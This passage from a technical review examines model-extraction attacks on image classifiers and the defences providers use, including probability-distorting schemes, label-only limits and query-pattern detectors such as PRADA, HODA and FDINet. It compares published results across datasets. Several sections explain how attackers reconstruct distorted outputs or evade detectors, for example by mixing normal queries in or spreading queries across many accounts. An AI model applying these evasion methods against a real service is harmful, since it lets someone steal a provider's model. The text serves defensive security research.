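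The variety of the queries may also matter more when there are many classes. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues queried their CIFAR-100 target with CIFAR-10 images, which cover only ten subjects, and the copy reached 51.09% when the target returned probabilities. TinyImageNet, which covers 200 subjects, gave 60.36%. Against the CIFAR-10 target, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet images gave almost the same result (79.86% and 78.86%). A query pool varied enough for ten classes may therefore be too narrow for a hundred, and an evaluator could mistake the pool's narrowness for an effect of the class count.

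Research on other kinds of data has the same problem. *Model Stealing Attack against Graph Classification with Authenticity, Uncertainty and Diversity* (2023) concludes that the difficulty of stealing a model is strongly correlated with the number of classes. It compares NCI1, which has two classes, with COIL-DEL, which has 100. An attacker with few real graphs did well on NCI1 but reached only around 20% on COIL-DEL. However, the two datasets contain quite different graphs, and random guessing scores about 50% with two equally common classes but 1% with 100. Better synthetic queries also raised the COIL-DEL result to around 70% without changing the number of classes.

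*First to Possess His Statistics* (2021) tests a model-extraction attack on tabular datasets, most of which have two classes. To study the effect of more classes, it switches to MNIST, where the attack does worse. But the attack generates its queries from summary statistics, which the paper notes are often useless for images, so the switch to images could also explain the drop. Arrhythmia, a tabular dataset with 16 classes, is a better comparison. Fidelity was lower on it than on the two-class tabular datasets, but the data differed as well as the number of classes, so the number of classes may not be the reason.

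### Changing only the number of classes

Distillation researchers have come closer to a controlled test by giving the same images coarser labels. Müller and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained small AlexNet networks to tell the groups apart. The networks reached 89.1% accuracy when trained with two-class labels and 90.1% with two-class probabilities from a larger network. They reached about 91.4% when the larger network divided each group into five subclasses of its own and supplied probabilities for all ten.

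Probabilities added only one point when there were two classes, as the information count predicts. But networks trained on the original ten-class labels and scored on the same two groups reached 91.3% without probabilities. The finer labels helped almost as much as probabilities for ten subclasses. The experiment shows how the number of classes changes the value of an answer, but it doesn't show how much harder a model with more classes is to copy, because the final task always had two classes. The small networks also learned from the larger network's own training images, which an attacker usually lacks.

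*Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) groups the CIFAR-10 classes into two coarse classes in several ways, which makes it less likely that one unusually easy or hard grouping decides the result. It also varies the number of coarse classes, using CIFAR-100, which has 20 ready-made ones.

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) studies a different attack, which tries to tell whether a particular record was in the target's training data. The researchers divided a collection of shopping records into 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes and trained a target on each version. They also compared CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 targets, each trained on 200 records per class, and the attack still did much better on CIFAR-100. Extraction researchers could likewise vary the number of classes within one dataset, or keep the number of records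 per class equal when comparing datasets.

A direct extraction test could train targets on 10, 20, 50 or all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with 500 training images per class each time. The attacker would use the same architecture, starting weights and query pool against every target, once with probabilities and once with labels. To separate the number of classes from the number of queries per class, the evaluator would need two sets of budgets:

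| Classes | Queries per class if the total stays at 50,000 | Total queries if each class gets 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 |

If the loss from switching to labels grows with the number of classes only when the total number of queries is fixed, a shortage of queries per class is the likely cause. If it also grows when each class gets 500 queries, the number of classes has an effect of its own, perhaps because the copy has more boundaries to learn.

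CIFAR-100 can also be used to test the effect of similarity between classes. Its 100 classes are divided into 20 groups of five related classes, so an evaluator can build one 20-class target from four complete groups and another by taking one class from each group. Both use the same number of classes, images and queries, but the classes in the target built from complete groups are much more alike. The evaluator should repeat every condition with several random choices of classes, since a few unusually easy ones could change the result.

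Targets with fewer classes will usually be more accurate, so target accuracy would again be a confounder. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't reuse an earlier target should train a new one until it performs about as well. Similarly, an evaluator could stop training the easier targets when they match the accuracy of the hardest, and report results for both the matched and the fully trained versions. The copies should start from random weights in at least one set of runs, because weights pretrained on ImageNet help more with some classes than with others.

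A smaller version needs only one CIFAR-100 target. The evaluator records its probabilities for 50,000 queries, then adds them up within each of the 20 coarse classes. Copies trained on the original and the summed probabilities would differ in the number of classes but share the same target and queries. This version needs no further queries, but it can't replace the others because the copy's task would still become easier as the classes merged.

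Explaining why CUB200 lost so much more than Caltech256 would require a separate test. An attacker could query the CUB200 target with 50,000 bird photographs from another collection, again with and without probabilities. If the loss fell from 22 points to around 10, poorly matched queries would be the main cause. If it stayed near 22, the similarity of the species would be the more likely explanation.

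## Defences that alter the model's answers

A provider can protect a model by putting less information into each answer or by making the answers misleading. The simplest defence returns only the top class. Rounding keeps one decimal place of each probability, so 0.26 becomes 0.3. More elaborate defences return a full list of probabilities but choose the values to spoil the training of an attacker's copy.

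Honest customers may need those probabilities too, for example to decide when a prediction is too uncertain to trust. Tang and colleagues measure the damage by adding up the changes over all classes. If f_k is the target's true probability for class k and r_k is the one it returns, then

distortion = Σ_k |r_k − f_k|

The distortion is 0 when nothing changes, and it can't exceed 2. A service that returns only labels in effect raises the top class's probability from f_top to 1 and lowers the rest to 0. The top class gains 1 − f_top and the others lose the same total, so the distortion is 2(1 − f_top). With K classes, f_top is at least 1/K, so the maximum is 2(1 − 1/K), or 1.80 for 10 classes and 1.99 for 256. Tang and colleagues measured exactly these maxima, so each target model must have assigned almost equal probabilities to all classes on at least one query.

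Such uncertain answers also explain why rounding does less damage with few classes. Rounding changes each probability by at most 0.05, so the distortion with ten classes is at most 0.5, and the largest on CIFAR-10 was 0.43. With more than 20 classes, an uncertain target can give every class a probability below 0.05. All the probabilities then round to zero and the distortion is 1.00, which was the largest distortion on CIFAR-100, CUB200 and Caltech256. An answer of all zeros no longer identifies a top class, but the label-only copies came out the same under rounding as under label-only output, so the experiment apparently kept the label available.

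### The limit on label-preserving defences

An attacker can always discard the probabilities that a label-preserving defence returns. The remaining labels are the ones that a label-only service would have returned for the same queries, so every label-only attack works exactly as it would against that service. Let A_none, A_label and A_D be the copy's accuracy under the strongest attack on the undefended target, the label-only service and the defended target. Then

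A_D ≥ A_label, and therefore A_none − A_D ≤ A_none − A_label

The right-hand side is the room for defence, the most that any label-preserving defence can take away from the attacker. The argument doesn't depend on how the defence works or on whether the attacker knows which one the provider uses. It also covers attackers who choose each query based on earlier labels, because the defended and undefended models return the same label at every step. It assumes that the provider answers every query at the usual price.

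The results of Tang and colleagues give the following figures. In every row, the strongest label-only attack was the smoothing attack.

| Target dataset | Classes | Strongest attack, probabilities | Strongest attack, labels only | Room for defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.86% | 86.16% | 1.70 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 65.96% | 61.19% | 4.77 points |
| Caltech256 | 256 | 83.00% | 75.81% | 7.19 points |
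| CUB200 | 200 | 71.28% | 53.33% | 17.95 points |

On CIFAR-10, a perfect label-preserving defence would make the copy misclassify only 170 more of the 10,000 test images. A test on CIFAR-10 alone therefore can't distinguish good label-preserving defences from poor ones.

These figures are estimates because they rely on the strongest attacks anyone tried. A better label-only attack would shrink the room, and a better attack on probabilities would enlarge it. The room also depends on the attacker's data. For an attacker who starts with 1,000 real images and generates the other queries, it grows to 12.22 points on CIFAR-10, 17.30 on CIFAR-100 and 31.14 on Caltech256, but shrinks slightly to 17.00 on CUB200. On the first three datasets, a defence tested only against that attacker could look more useful than it is, because attackers with natural images make better copies and leave less room.

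### Three ways to distort the probabilities

The reverse sigmoid defence makes confident answers look less confident. It returns

r_k = α · [f_k − β · (s(γ · s⁻¹(f_k)) − 1/2)]

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), s⁻¹ is its inverse, γ controls the shape of the change, β controls its size, and α rescales the results to add up to one. Before rescaling, the formula takes up to β/2 from a probability near one and adds up to β/2 to a probability near zero.

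Tang and colleagues wanted a maximum distortion of about 1.0 on every dataset, and they needed very different values of β to get it. A short calculation shows why. If the target is completely confident, the top class has 1 − β/2 before rescaling and each of the other K − 1 classes has β/2. The total is 1 + (K − 2)β/2, so the returned probability of the top class is

r_top = (1 − β/2) / (1 + (K − 2)β/2)

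The distortion is 2(1 − r_top), which equals 1.0 when r_top is one half. Solving for β gives β = 2/K.

| Target dataset | Classes (K) | 2/K | β in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| CUB200 | 200 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Caltech256 | 256 | 0.0078 | 0.008 |

The number of classes explains almost all of the variation in β. Each near-zero class receives a small addition, and these add up quickly with 256 classes. Using CIFAR-10's β = 0.2 on Caltech256 would raise the distortion of a fully confident answer from 1.0 to about 1.93, so the evaluation would test a much harsher version of the defence.

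Maximising angular deviation (MAD), a defence by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, aims at the copy's training directly. When a copy trains on an answer r, its weights move in the direction Gᵀr, where row k of the matrix G holds the derivatives of the copy's log-probability for class k with respect to its weights. The provider looks for the answer that turns this direction as far as possible from the correct one:

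maximise ‖Gᵀr/‖Gᵀr‖ − Gᵀf/‖Gᵀf‖‖²

Both terms have length one, so the expression equals 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. The provider searches only valid probabilities that keep the top class and stay within the distortion limit. Since the provider can't see the attacker's copy, it computes G from a network with random weights.

ModelGuard-W instead tries to make the returned probabilities as wrong as possible under the same restrictions. It solves

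minimise Σ_k r_k · log f_k

The logarithm is most negative for the classes to which the target gives the lowest probability, so the solution moves probability to them. Suppose the target's unaltered answer is 0.70 for wren, 0.20 for sparrow, 0.09 for finch and 0.01 for gull, and the distortion limit is 1.0. ModelGuard-W returns about 0.5 for wren and 0.5 for gull, with wren slightly higher, which is a distortion of 0.98. A copy trained on this answer learns to give gull almost as much probability as wren, and sparrow almost none. The sum is linear in r, so standard methods can solve the problem exactly.

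### Attackers who undo the distortion

An attacker who knows the defence can try to reconstruct the true probabilities. In the D-DAE attack, the attacker trains 20 small models, applies the defence to their answers, and trains a network to turn the altered answers back into the originals. The partial Bayes attack, by Tang and colleagues, uses a table of a million possible true answers and the altered version of each. For each answer received, the attacker finds the entries whose altered versions nearly match it and averages their originals. If the table were complete, this average would have the smallest possible expected squared error.

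ModelGuard-S is meant to withstand such attacks by giving many different true answers the same reply. The provider keeps a separate list of stored answers for each top class. When a new query arrives, the provider

1. computes the true answer and opens the list for its top class;
2. looks for the first stored answer within the distortion limit;
3. returns that stored answer or, if there is none, adds the true answer to the end of the list and returns it.

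If the list for "wren" begins with the answer in the example above, a later answer of 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30 is only 0.58 away. The provider returns the stored answer, and the attacker can't tell which of the two was the true one. Tang and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the attacker's error. For N queries and K classes,

expected squared error ≥ (N·K / 2πe) · exp(2h / (N·K))

where h is the entropy of the true answers given the returned ones, a measure of how uncertain they remain. Grouping more answers together raises h, and no method of reconstruction can get below the bound.

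The order of the list matters because a repeated query must get the same reply. One variant returned the nearest stored answer instead of the first suitable one. Resending the same 50,000 images to it changed between 2,071 and 2,443 replies on each of the three targets with at least 100 classes, but only 393 on CIFAR-10. Each change gives the attacker a clue to the true answer, so a test on CIFAR-10 alone would have made this leak look much smaller.

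### How much of the room the defences use

The table shows how far each defence lowered the copy's accuracy, in percentage points, when the defended and the undefended target each faced the strongest attack tested against it.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse sigmoid | 1.28 | 0.52 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| MAD | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Rounding | 0.49 | 1.13 | 1.24 | 4.95 |
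| ModelGuard-W | 2.23 | 3.42 | 2.17 | 3.59 |
| ModelGuard-S | 2.50 | 6.22 | 7.83 | 15.72 |
| Room for defence (labels only) | 1.70 | 4.77 | 7.19 | 17.95 |

A defence that keeps the top label cannot beat label-only output, because an attacker can discard everything except the label. ModelGuard-S appears to beat it on three datasets, and ModelGuard-W appears to on CIFAR-10, because Tang and colleagues ran the smoothing attack on the altered probabilities and a label-only attack without smoothing, but did not combine the two against these defences. An attacker could reduce ModelGuard-S's answers to labels, smooth them, and get the same 86.16%, 61.19% and 75.81% as against a label-only service, which would remove the apparent lead of 0.64 to 1.45 points.

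With that correction, ModelGuard-S gives all of the protection of label-only output on three datasets and 88% of it on CUB200, so the better argument for using it is its value to honest customers. Tang and colleagues tested whether a customer could still use the returned confidence to recognise unfamiliar images. They scored this by the chance that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. With ModelGuard-S, the score stayed at 0.8 or more up to a distortion limit of 0.75, and mostly above 0.7 up to a limit of 1.5. Label-only output scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

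The reverse sigmoid and MAD achieve almost none of the possible reduction on the three datasets with many classes. Their reductions on CIFAR-10 look similar in size only because so little reduction is possible there. The differences on CIFAR-10 are also too small to rank the defences with any confidence, since the comparison gives only one figure for each combination of attack and defence, with no spread over repeated runs.

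The effect of ModelGuard-W depends heavily on the attack. Against the basic attack, it lowered the copy's accuracy by 12.26 points on CIFAR-10, 12.87 on CIFAR-100, 26.98 on Caltech256 and 39.14 on CUB200. Against the partial Bayes attack, the reduction on CUB200 was only 3.59 points. But that attack has an advantage no real attacker would have, because Tang and colleagues filled the table it uses with variations on the target's true answers. They limited this advantage by making the variations wide, and the table did not show which answer belonged to which image. If the attacks that use this table are excluded, the best tested attack on ModelGuard-W was training on labels alone, on all four datasets, so a real attacker might gain nothing from ModelGuard-W's probabilities.

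### Newer defences that keep the top label

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, adapted a defence for language models to image classifiers. The provider trains a small stand-in for the attacker's copy and estimates, for each class k, how much a slightly higher probability for that class would worsen it. Call this estimate Δ_k. The provider returns

r = softmax(log f + λ(x) · Δ)

where softmax turns the adjusted scores back into probabilities and λ(x) sets the strength of the change for query x. With the same strength for every query, the method often changed the top class. At a strength of 0.5 on CIFAR-100, it cost the target 12.2 points of accuracy and the copy only 5.9. ADS-C avoids this by limiting the strength separately for each query:

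λ(x) = the smallest value of (gap_j − m) / c_j, but no less than 0 and no more than λ

Here gap_j is the top class's lead over class j in log-probability, c_j is the rate at which the change reduces that lead, and m is a small safety margin. The minimum covers only the classes whose c_j is positive. Ullah and Khojasteh prove that the top class always stays the same.

| Target dataset | Classes | Median top probability | Copy, no defence | Copy, ADS-C | Copy, labels only |
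|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | above 0.99999 | 81.44% | 51.80% | 81.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.994 | 47.34% | 29.95% | 47.01% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.9996 | 47.84% | 34.51% | not reported |

An attacker who trains on the returned probabilities loses 29.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.4 on CIFAR-100, but one who discards them loses almost nothing. The room for defence is −0.11 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100, within the variation between repeated runs. Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge that the defence does not affect a label-only attacker. They present the result as a reversal of the usual incentive, since the probabilities are now worse for training than the labels, but this matters only if attackers keep using the probabilities.

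The room for defence on CIFAR-100 is much smaller in the ADS-C experiments than the 4.77 points in the ModelGuard experiments, although both used the same target dataset and number of images. The query data probably explain much of the difference. In the ADS-C experiments, the attacker sent the target's own training images, for which the probabilities add little information to the label. In the ModelGuard experiments, the attacker sent unrelated photographs to targets that had learned to spread their probabilities across classes on unfamiliar images. The networks and starting weights also differed. Room for defence therefore depends on the combination of target, queries and attacks, so a single figure for CIFAR-100 can be misleading.

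A model with more classes does not necessarily give more spread-out answers. The Tiny-ImageNet target was more confident than the CIFAR-100 target despite having twice as many classes. Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that a model's quality determines its confidence, and point out that the Tiny-ImageNet target had started from ImageNet weights. Three targets are too few to establish that conclusion.

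Raising the temperature to 4, which spreads the probabilities more evenly without changing their order, improved the copy by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on Tiny-ImageNet, but made it 1.0 point worse on CIFAR-10. A provider who returns softened probabilities can therefore help attackers on one dataset but not on another.

*Model-Guardian* (2025) describes another defence of this kind, which combines detection with "deceptive predictions" that change the probabilities but keep the order of the classes. The paper tests it against data-free attacks. The order gives the attacker more information than a single label would, because it still shows that a wren looks more like a sparrow than like a gull. Such a defence can protect the model no better than returning the ranked classes without probabilities.

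*Model Privacy* (2025) tested several defences on a two-class task, where an attacker could get a copy with 90% of the target's performance for as little as $10. One defence pushed confident answers towards the opposite class without changing the label, and the attacker did about as well as with no defence. This is expected, because with two classes the label already contains most of the useful information. The paper's own defence, Misleading Shift, worked much better. Its errors depend on one another across queries, so they may not average out as independent errors would.

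### Reversing the copy's training

A defence that sometimes returns the wrong class escapes the limit, at a cost to honest customers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, try to make the copy's training run backwards. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the copy's logits is g − r, where g is the copy's current output and r is the answer it trains on. An honest answer gives g − f. If the provider returns r = 2g − f instead, the gradient becomes

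g − (2g − f) = −(g − f)

which has the same size and the opposite direction, so each training step takes the copy further from the target.

The provider can't see g, so it estimates g by averaging the outputs of several models it has trained on small parts of the data. The formula 2g − f can give impossible probabilities. For example, if f is (0.9, 0.1) and g is (0.4, 0.6), the result is (−0.1, 1.1). QUEEN then returns the valid answer whose direction is closest, here (0, 1), which changes the top class from the first to the second.

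To limit the harm to ordinary customers, QUEEN reverses only some answers. It works roughly as follows:

1. A small network turns the target's internal features for each image into a point on a plane. The training images of each class form a cluster, and a circle around the cluster's centre marks the sensitive region.
2. A query that lands inside the circle covers a small disc around its point. The provider keeps track of how much of the circle a customer's queries have covered.
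3. The provider answers such queries honestly until the covered share passes a threshold, 0.2 in the main experiments, and then starts reversing answers.
4. For a query outside the circle, the provider shifts the features towards a distant class and stops just before the label would change.

The circles are based on a test with MNIST, in which models trained on images near the cluster centres did better than those trained on images at the edges.

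Chen and colleagues used the same four target datasets, query pools and network types as the ModelGuard study. The "direct" column below gives results for an attacker who trains on the answers as they arrive. The last two columns give the result of the strongest attack on a label-only service and the accuracy the target lost under QUEEN.

| Target dataset | Copy, no defence | Copy, QUEEN, direct | Copy, QUEEN, strongest attack | Copy, label-only service | Target accuracy lost |
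|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.42% | 10.00% | 84.24% | 85.24% | 2.73 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.74% | 1.0% | 58.37% | 61.43% | 1.89 points |
| CUB200 | 80.79% | 0.5% | 70.19% | 76.51% | 1.71 points |
| Caltech256 | 83.57% | 0.39% | 72.44% | 76.04% | 3.68 points |

A copy trained directly on the defended model's answers does no better than random guessing on any dataset. But on CIFAR-10, an attacker who discards the probabilities and uses only the labels reaches 81.17% accuracy without knowing anything about the defence. The partial Bayes attack raises this to 84.24%, only 3.18 points below the undefended result.

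Ullah and Khojasteh suggest a useful test for defences that reduce the target's accuracy. If the target loses a point for every point the copy loses, the provider could have achieved as much by deploying a worse model. Whether QUEEN passes this test depends on the dataset. Compared with a label-only service, it lowers the copy's accuracy by a further 1.00 point on CIFAR-10 but lowers the target's by 2.73, so it fails there. On Caltech256 the losses are about equal, at 3.60 points for the copy and 3.68 for the target. The copy loses more than the target on CIFAR-100 (3.06 points against 1.89) and CUB200 (6.32 against 1.71).

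Even the good results may be too favourable, because Chen and colleagues smoothed QUEEN's altered probabilities but not the labels taken from them. On CIFAR-100, smoothing raised the copy of the label-only service from 54.47% to 61.43%. A copy trained on QUEEN's labels reached 53.47% without smoothing. If smoothing also added about seven points here, the copy would reach about 60%, which is higher than the 58.37% listed for the strongest attack.

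The CUB200 row should also be read with caution. The label-only comparison implies room of 2.18 points on CIFAR-10, 5.31 on CIFAR-100 and 7.53 on Caltech256, all close to the ModelGuard figures. On CUB200 it implies only 4.28 points, compared with 17.95 from the ModelGuard results. With synthetic queries and no defence, Chen and colleagues report 64.23% on CUB200, almost the same as their 64.69% on Caltech256 but far above the 28.48% that Tang and colleagues report on CUB200. An unreported difference in set-up or a mistake could explain this. Neither figure for the room on CUB200 is reliable until someone repeats the experiment.

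### Replacing the target with models that are hard to copy

MISLEADER, by Cheng and colleagues, changes the model that produces the answers. The provider trains a replacement d to agree with the target f while a simulated attacker's copy s tries to imitate d. The replacement minimises

average loss(f, d) on training images − λ · average loss(s, d) on altered training images

The first term keeps the replacement accurate, the second rewards it for being hard to imitate, and λ sets the balance between them. The loss in the first term also uses the true labels. In each round, the provider first trains the simulated copy on d's answers to cropped, flipped and recoloured training images, then updates the replacement's weights. The provider repeats the process for three different architectures and returns the average of the three replacements' probabilities.

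The table gives the copy's accuracy before and after the defence. In the data-free tests, the copy was a LeNet5 on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on the other two datasets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free, probabilities | 98.76% → 11.81% | 87.36% → 40.70% | 58.72% → 15.28% |
| Data-free, labels only | not reported | 84.67% → 71.04% | 72.57% → 55.82% |
| Knockoff Nets | 90.18% → 40.35% | 85.39% → 54.85% | 53.04% → 28.76% |
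| Target's own accuracy | 98.91% → 98.93% | 94.91% → 95.46% | 76.71% → 78.15% |

On CIFAR-10, MISLEADER cuts the copy's accuracy by 46.66 points if the attacker uses probabilities and by 13.63 points if the attacker uses only labels. The accuracy of the best copy from either kind of attack falls by 16.32 points, from 87.36% to 71.04%. On CIFAR-100, the best copy's accuracy falls by 16.75 points, and the best attack was label-only even without the defence. The 87-point drop on MNIST isn't comparable with these because it leaves out label-only attacks, which did best against MISLEADER on the other two datasets.

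Whether MISLEADER is more effective against Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 depends on the measure. It lowers the copy's accuracy by 49.83 percentage points on MNIST, 30.54 on CIFAR-10 and 24.28 on CIFAR-100. As a share of the undefended copy's accuracy, these drops are 55%, 36% and 46%, so the relative drop is larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

The replacement became harder to copy from labels alone, even though its own accuracy rose. This is possible because it is a different model, which may give different labels to strange synthetic images while still classifying ordinary ones correctly. It isn't the best defence in every test. DNF, an earlier defence that varies how much of the network processes each query, did better against the label-only attack on CIFAR-100, where it held a ResNet-18 copy to 52.98% accuracy.

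Cheng and colleagues don't report an attack that queries the model with natural photographs and receives only labels. In the ModelGuard experiments, copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier made this way reached 83.51% accuracy, or 86.16% with smoothing. MISLEADER's replacement model, with 95.46% accuracy, probably gives sensible labels to many natural photographs, so this attack might recover much of the accuracy that copies lose under the defence. Cheng and colleagues also leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

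### When the attacker uses only labels

Other defences against label-only attackers have been less successful. Oliynyk and colleagues tested one defence that slightly alters each input and another that returns the most common label in a small region around the input. Both change only a small share of predictions, and in most cases the copy lost no more than one percentage point. Writing before MISLEADER appeared, they concluded that no existing defence of this type stops label-only attacks on image classifiers.

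A provider can also return wrong labels at random. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested a defence that flips 10% of the predictions of graph classifiers. The paper's attack still did better than the attacks it was compared with. Honest customers would have received the same wrong answers.

Giving false answers only to suspicious customers would do less harm to honest ones. *D-ADD*, which examines recent queries in groups, tests an attacker who mixes a few images like the target's training data into a larger set of other images. With 500 such images against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the defence reduced the copy's accuracy from 87.38% to 11.01%. Training on the 500 images alone gave 36.28%, so this attacker would do better to ignore the answers for the other images. On MNIST, 600 such images alone gave 91.94%, compared with 10.81% for the full mixture under the defence. On CIFAR-100,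 500 images alone gave only 9.67%. An attacker can therefore still get a good copy on an easy dataset such as MNIST, even when the defence falsifies every suspicious answer.

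## Defences that inspect queries or identify copies

A provider can look for customers whose queries suggest an attack and block them, give them false answers or charge them more, instead of altering every answer. If that fails, it can still try to show that a rival's model is a copy. Most checks on queries assume that an attacker lacks the target's training data and has to send other images, which look different from an honest customer's. How much they differ depends on the combination of target dataset and query dataset, so a detector may catch every attacker on one pair of datasets and miss most on another.

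Tests of these checks report a detection rate, the share of attackers flagged, and a false-alarm rate, the share of honest customers flagged. Even small false-alarm rates matter, because honest customers far outnumber attackers. In tests of one detector, HODA, on one CIFAR-10 classifier, the false-alarm rate was 0.02% with one choice of images standing in for honest traffic and 5.27% with another. If 100,000 customers included ten attackers, HODA would wrongly flag about 20 customers at the lower rate and about 5,270 at the higher one.

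### Distances between queries

PRADA computes how far each new query x_i is from the nearest earlier query by the same customer:

d_i = min over j < i of ‖x_i − x_j‖

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. PRADA assumes that an honest customer's distances follow a bell curve. It raises an alarm when a customer's distances score below a threshold on the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard test for that shape.

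Jacobian-based augmentation distorts the distribution of distances between queries because it makes each new image by changing every pixel value of an earlier one by a fixed step. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so with a step of 0.1 the new image is about 0.1 × √3072 = 5.5 away from the earlier one. Thousands of queries at nearly the same distance produce a spike. Photographs from a public collection aren't made from one another in this way, and their distances can look ordinary.

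Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, who developed HODA, later tested PRADA on batches of 500 queries. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) did the same, and also used a set of skin-cancer images and CelebA, a set of face photographs that its target model sorted by gender.

| Target dataset | Tested by | Jacobian-based attacks detected | KnockoffNet detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Sadeghzadeh and colleagues | 94–97% | 2–4% | 0.05% |
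| CIFAR-100 | Sadeghzadeh and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yao and colleagues | 100% | 28% | 36% |
| GTSRB | Yao and colleagues | 97% | 0% | 9% |
| CelebA | Yao and colleagues | 100% | 3% | 6% |
| Skin cancer | Yao and colleagues | 98% | 28% | 1% |

PRADA usually catches synthetic queries but misses natural photographs. In the second CIFAR-10 row, it flagged KnockoffNet attackers less often than honest customers. On CIFAR-100, it needed 1,000 queries to catch 67–74% of the Jacobian-based attackers and still caught no KnockoffNet attackers. A looser threshold wouldn't have helped there, because when the attacker sent CIFAR-10 images, PRADA's score rated a random attacker as more suspicious than a random honest customer only 13% of the time.

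The two studies report false-alarm rates of 0.05% and 36% for CIFAR-10, although they used almost the same threshold (0.973 and 0.97). Something else must explain the gap, perhaps how each study prepared the images or simulated honest customers.

### How hard the queries are for the target

HODA uses copies of the target model that the provider saved during training (11 in the main version). A query's hardness is the position of the earliest copy whose predicted label matches that of every later copy. A clear photograph of a lorry may get its final label from the first copy, while the label for an unfamiliar object may keep changing until the last few copies.

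After 100 queries, HODA makes a histogram of the customer's hardness values and compares it with the average histogram for normal images. It measures the distance between the two as one minus their correlation. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues drew 40,000 random sets of normal images and used the largest distance as the threshold. They then simulated 10,000 attackers and 10,000 honest customers, who sent images from the target dataset's own test set.

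| Target dataset | KnockoffNet query data | Threshold | Attackers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet | 0.154 | 100% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet | 0.349 | 100% | 0.02% |
| CUB200 | ImageNet | 0.393 | 100% | 0.02% |
| Caltech256 | ImageNet | 0.420 | 100% | 0.01% |

An attacker blocked after 100 queries can train only an inaccurate copy. Copies trained on 100 answers reached 17–18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3–4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 79–80% and 51–60% for copies trained on 50,000.

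The thresholds show that even honest traffic varies by dataset. Most CIFAR-10 test images are easy, so their histogram has a strong peak that a random set of 100 images will roughly reproduce. CIFAR-100 has more hard images and a flatter histogram, so random sets differ more from the average. At least one set of ordinary CIFAR-100 images was 0.349 from the average, more than twice the CIFAR-10 threshold. A provider who reused the CIFAR-10 threshold would flag some honest customers.

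The detection rates are the same throughout, but the honest customers in these tests are unusually easy to recognise because their images come from the same collection as the training data. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 classifier with honest customers who sent photographs from STL-10, a dataset drawn from ImageNet, using only the nine of its ten classes that CIFAR-10 shares. False alarms rose from 0.02% to 5.27%. Raising the threshold to about 0.25 nearly eliminated the false alarms and hardly affected detection, but a provider can choose that threshold only after seeing how real customers' images differ from the test set.

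The same STL-10 customers counted as attackers when they queried the CIFAR-100 classifier, and HODA flagged all of them. The detector measures how unfamiliar the images are and has no information about a customer's purpose, so it can also flag an honest customer who sends the wrong kind of photograph.

VarDetect detects attackers by comparing compressed versions of a customer's images with compressed versions of normal images. With 500 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it caught every attacker who used TinyImageNet but only 74% of those who used CIFAR-100, which comes from the same source collection as CIFAR-10.

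An attacker can also hide among normal queries. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 normal images to mix in, which the attacker reused when they ran out. HODA still detected most attackers if it inspected enough queries, except KnockoffNet attackers on CIFAR-10 whose traffic was 90% normal. An attacker with that mix has to send ten queries for every useful one. Splitting 50,000 queries across accounts that each send only 100 would take 500 accounts.

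Yao and colleagues propose a test that detects such colluding accounts by how similar their queries are, and report more than 91% accuracy. But each account in that experiment sent 50,000 queries, so the result is weak evidence of how well the test would detect an attacker who sends 100 queries from each of 500 accounts.

### Distances from typical training images

FDINet, the detector of Yao and colleagues, compares each query with "anchor" images, which are the training images that the target classifies most confidently. They used 100 anchors per class on CIFAR-10 and 20 on the other datasets. If the target assigns query x to class c, FDINet measures the distance to each anchor j of that class at each of five layers l of the network:

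I_{j,l} = ‖F_l(x) − F_l(x_{c,j})‖

where F_l gives the network's internal features at layer l. On CIFAR-10 this produces 5 × 100 = 500 distances. A small second network turns them into a verdict on the query, and the provider averages the verdicts over a batch. The table gives the results for KnockoffNet. The first two result columns are for batches of 50 queries, and the last is for an attacker who altered the queries to evade FDINet.

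| Target dataset | Attacker's images | Detected | False alarms | Detected after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 80.3% | 4.1% | 32.1% |
| GTSRB | Chinese traffic signs (TSRD) | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| CelebA | Faces (LFW) | 83.9% | 0.3% | 87.0% |
| Skin cancer | Skin images (BCN20000) | 88.7% | 0% | 64.0% |

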